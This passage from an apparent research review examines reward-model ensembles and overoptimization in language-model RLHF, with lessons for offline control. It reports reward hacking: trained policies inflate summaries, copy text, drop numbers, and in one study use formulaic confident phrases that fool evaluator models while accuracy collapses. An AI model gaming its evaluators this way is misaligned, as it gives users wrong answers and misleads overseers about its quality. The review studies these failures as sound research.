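In the last row, models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen summary 0.53 lower than the selecting model did, while models from its own run scored it only 0.25 lower. Models from the same run therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate that models from other runs revealed, and under 30% of it for the two smaller sizes. These numbers come close to measuring shared error directly, but they leave out any error common to all 25 models.

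Earlier, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons to label, and they suspected this was because the models shared a pretrained network. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this suspicion. They built *pretrain ensembles*, whose five members came from different pretraining runs, and *finetune ensembles*, whose members shared one run. On the Reddit task, with the largest models and ensembles that averaged their members' scores, the summary that a pretrain ensemble ranked highest among 64 beat the original policy's summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons.

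Subtracting the standard deviation did not help here. It gave the pretrain ensemble a win rate of 89.5%, while taking the lowest score gave 88.3%. The most pessimistic rules slightly outperformed the others only with smaller reward models.

Under reinforcement learning, the size of the reward models mattered more than the choice of ensemble. These are the larger model's scores on the Reddit task with the weakest KL penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues tried (a weight of 0.01) and with averaged rewards:

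| Size of reward models | Single | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

In the first row, every policy was overoptimized. Strengthening the KL penalty tenfold raised the single-model policy's score from −1.78 to −0.40 and the pretrain-ensemble policy's score from −0.82 to −0.37. In the last row, the two ensembles scored about the same, so different pretraining runs don't always give an advantage.

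### Exploits that all the members reward

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the answers themselves with the preference data, and identified five ways in which reinforcement learning had changed them drastically:

- The assistant's answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half were.
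- The Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied longer passages from the post. The longest stretch in common with it doubled.
- The summaries trained not to contradict their source became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

These changes appeared both with pretrain ensembles and with their individual members. Some exaggerate a real preference, since people had chosen slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying. Leaving out details is an easy way to avoid contradicting a source, so it's not surprising that all five reward models favoured it. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

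Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes answers into that distant region, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Two details weaken the evidence somewhat. Nobody judged whether the lists or the longer summaries were worse, so the experiment shows a large departure from the data more clearly than a loss of quality. The experiment also used only the average of the members' scores. Policies trained on three of the five individual members reached the 50% level for lists, so using the lowest score instead might have discouraged lists. That would have done little about the shorter summaries, which all five members encouraged.

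### Why the two studies sound different

Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since in both studies ensembles beat single reward models but did not prevent overoptimization under reinforcement learning without a sufficiently large KL penalty.

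The two studies took their reference scores from different sources. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model produced the training labels, so apart from the deliberate noise, the reward models learned from the same judgments used in the test. If the gold model gave long answers higher scores, long answers counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and trained their main evaluator on the same preferences as the ensemble. They suspected that its errors might be correlated with the ensemble's, so they added a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge and found more overoptimization. Afrin and Shihab describe this weakness of relying on a single anchor, which here makes the ensemble look better than it is.

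The optimizers also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, and repeated this for several KL weights. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 steps and took the divergence and the score from the same run. With more training, the policies of Coste and colleagues might therefore have reached higher learned scores at any given divergence and exploited the reward models further. This argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, where Coste and colleagues searched through up to 12,500 answers and Eisenstein and colleagues through at most 64.

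Later work has not settled whether the variance penalty improves on the average. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) trained policies on an ensemble of four reward models that differed in their seeds, and compared them with a policy trained on a single reward model merged from several specialized parts. With another language model as judge, the best version of the merged model won 22% of comparisons against the averaged ensemble and lost 18%. It won 28% and lost 12% against the lowest-score rule, and won 24% and lost 14% against the variance penalty. By this indirect measure, the average was the best of the three ensemble rules. Scoring answers with the four models took about four times as long as with one.

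*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from an averaged reward model carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the original model's answers. Adding members to the ensemble brings them close only if the members' shared error is small.

### Four evaluators and a checkable answer

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran the clearest test of an ensemble against a true score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Their method, RLME, computes the reward without the correct answers. An evaluator model reads the problem and the solution, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

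When the model being trained also served as the evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and often just repeated the final answer.

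They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators rewarded even when the solution was wrong.

This ensemble was far more diverse than one whose members differ only in their seeds. Rentschler and Roberts did not subtract a disagreement penalty, but their reward was still somewhat pessimistic because an average of logarithms falls sharply if one evaluator gives a low probability. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one puts it at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.31. An ordinary average of the probabilities would have been 0.75. The collapse happened despite this diversity and pessimism, which suggests that the evaluators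 all tended to approve confident-sounding solutions.

Giving a single evaluator some of the correct answers helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in its prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may be another reason. An evaluator that sees the correct answer might give a wrong solution a "Yes" probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2. Even on 1% of problems, that lowers the average reward by 0.09, about as much as a misleading phrase adds if it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 on all the others.

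### Does a cautious start help?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution during offline training protects a policy that continues to learn afterwards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping it closer to the original model. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems, using the average score from three reward models as the reward. They measured exploitation by adding up, over the whole run, how much the reward's growth exceeded the growth in true accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest for the most conservative version, and they conclude that conservative offline training makes exploitation worse.

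The evidence for this is weak, because three results fall into any given order by chance one time in six. The measure also divides both scores by their starting values plus a constant of about 0.0000001. In the least conservative run, the gap between reward and accuracy fell as low as −3 million, which is what the formula gives if no answer was correct at the start and 36% were later. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that accuracy grew faster than the reward, but the text describes it as the opposite. A run that starts at zero accuracy would get a low damage total as soon as it solved some problems, even if the policy was exploiting the reward models.

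The proposed mechanism is not convincing either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the answers less varied, but their measure of variety was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, and they derive the opposite relationship in their detailed proof. Disagreement among the reward models rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the experiment did not penalize it. The KL penalty in the second phase also grew with conservatism, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points.

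### Lessons for control

The results on pretraining seeds apply most directly to the ensemble on the four-legged robot, whose members also share most of their network. The dynamics models in MOPO and MOReL share no weights, so they are more like pretrain ensembles. But even pretrain ensembles left some exploits, and their members had learned from different samples of text, whereas dynamics models often learn from one recorded dataset.

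The comparison between reward models also suggests a test that needs no simulator. Researchers could set aside a few dynamics models, preferably with a different architecture, that neither the planner nor the policy uses, and estimate the finished policy's return in them. A return much lower than in the models used for optimization would reveal exploitation, but a small drop would not rule it out, because the reserved models may share the same errors.

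The benefit of combining guards should also carry over. An ensemble with a small KL penalty worked better than a large KL penalty alone, and on some tasks MSG similarly needs a term that favours recorded actions. The RLME result with 1% of the answers suggests that a few real trials could help a robot more than many additional ensemble members. But in RLME the correct answers covered problems the policy was then training on, so they could correct its latest exploits, which a dataset recorded before training cannot do.

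Reward models are a simpler case than control in that the next state is the text written so far, which is known exactly, and best-of-n selection uses no Q-function. Edge-of-reach states and exploding values, which may account for much of the benefit of penalties on D4RL, therefore cannot explain why ensembles help in best-of-n selection. The gains there come from scoring the answers better, so they don't show how fast an ensemble's errors accumulate over a rollout or how large λ should be for a walking robot.

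Staying close to the original policy is also less limiting for language models than for robots. A pretrained language model already writes plausible answers, so a small improvement on them is useful. A robot dataset may contain only random movements, and a policy that stays close to those will never walk.
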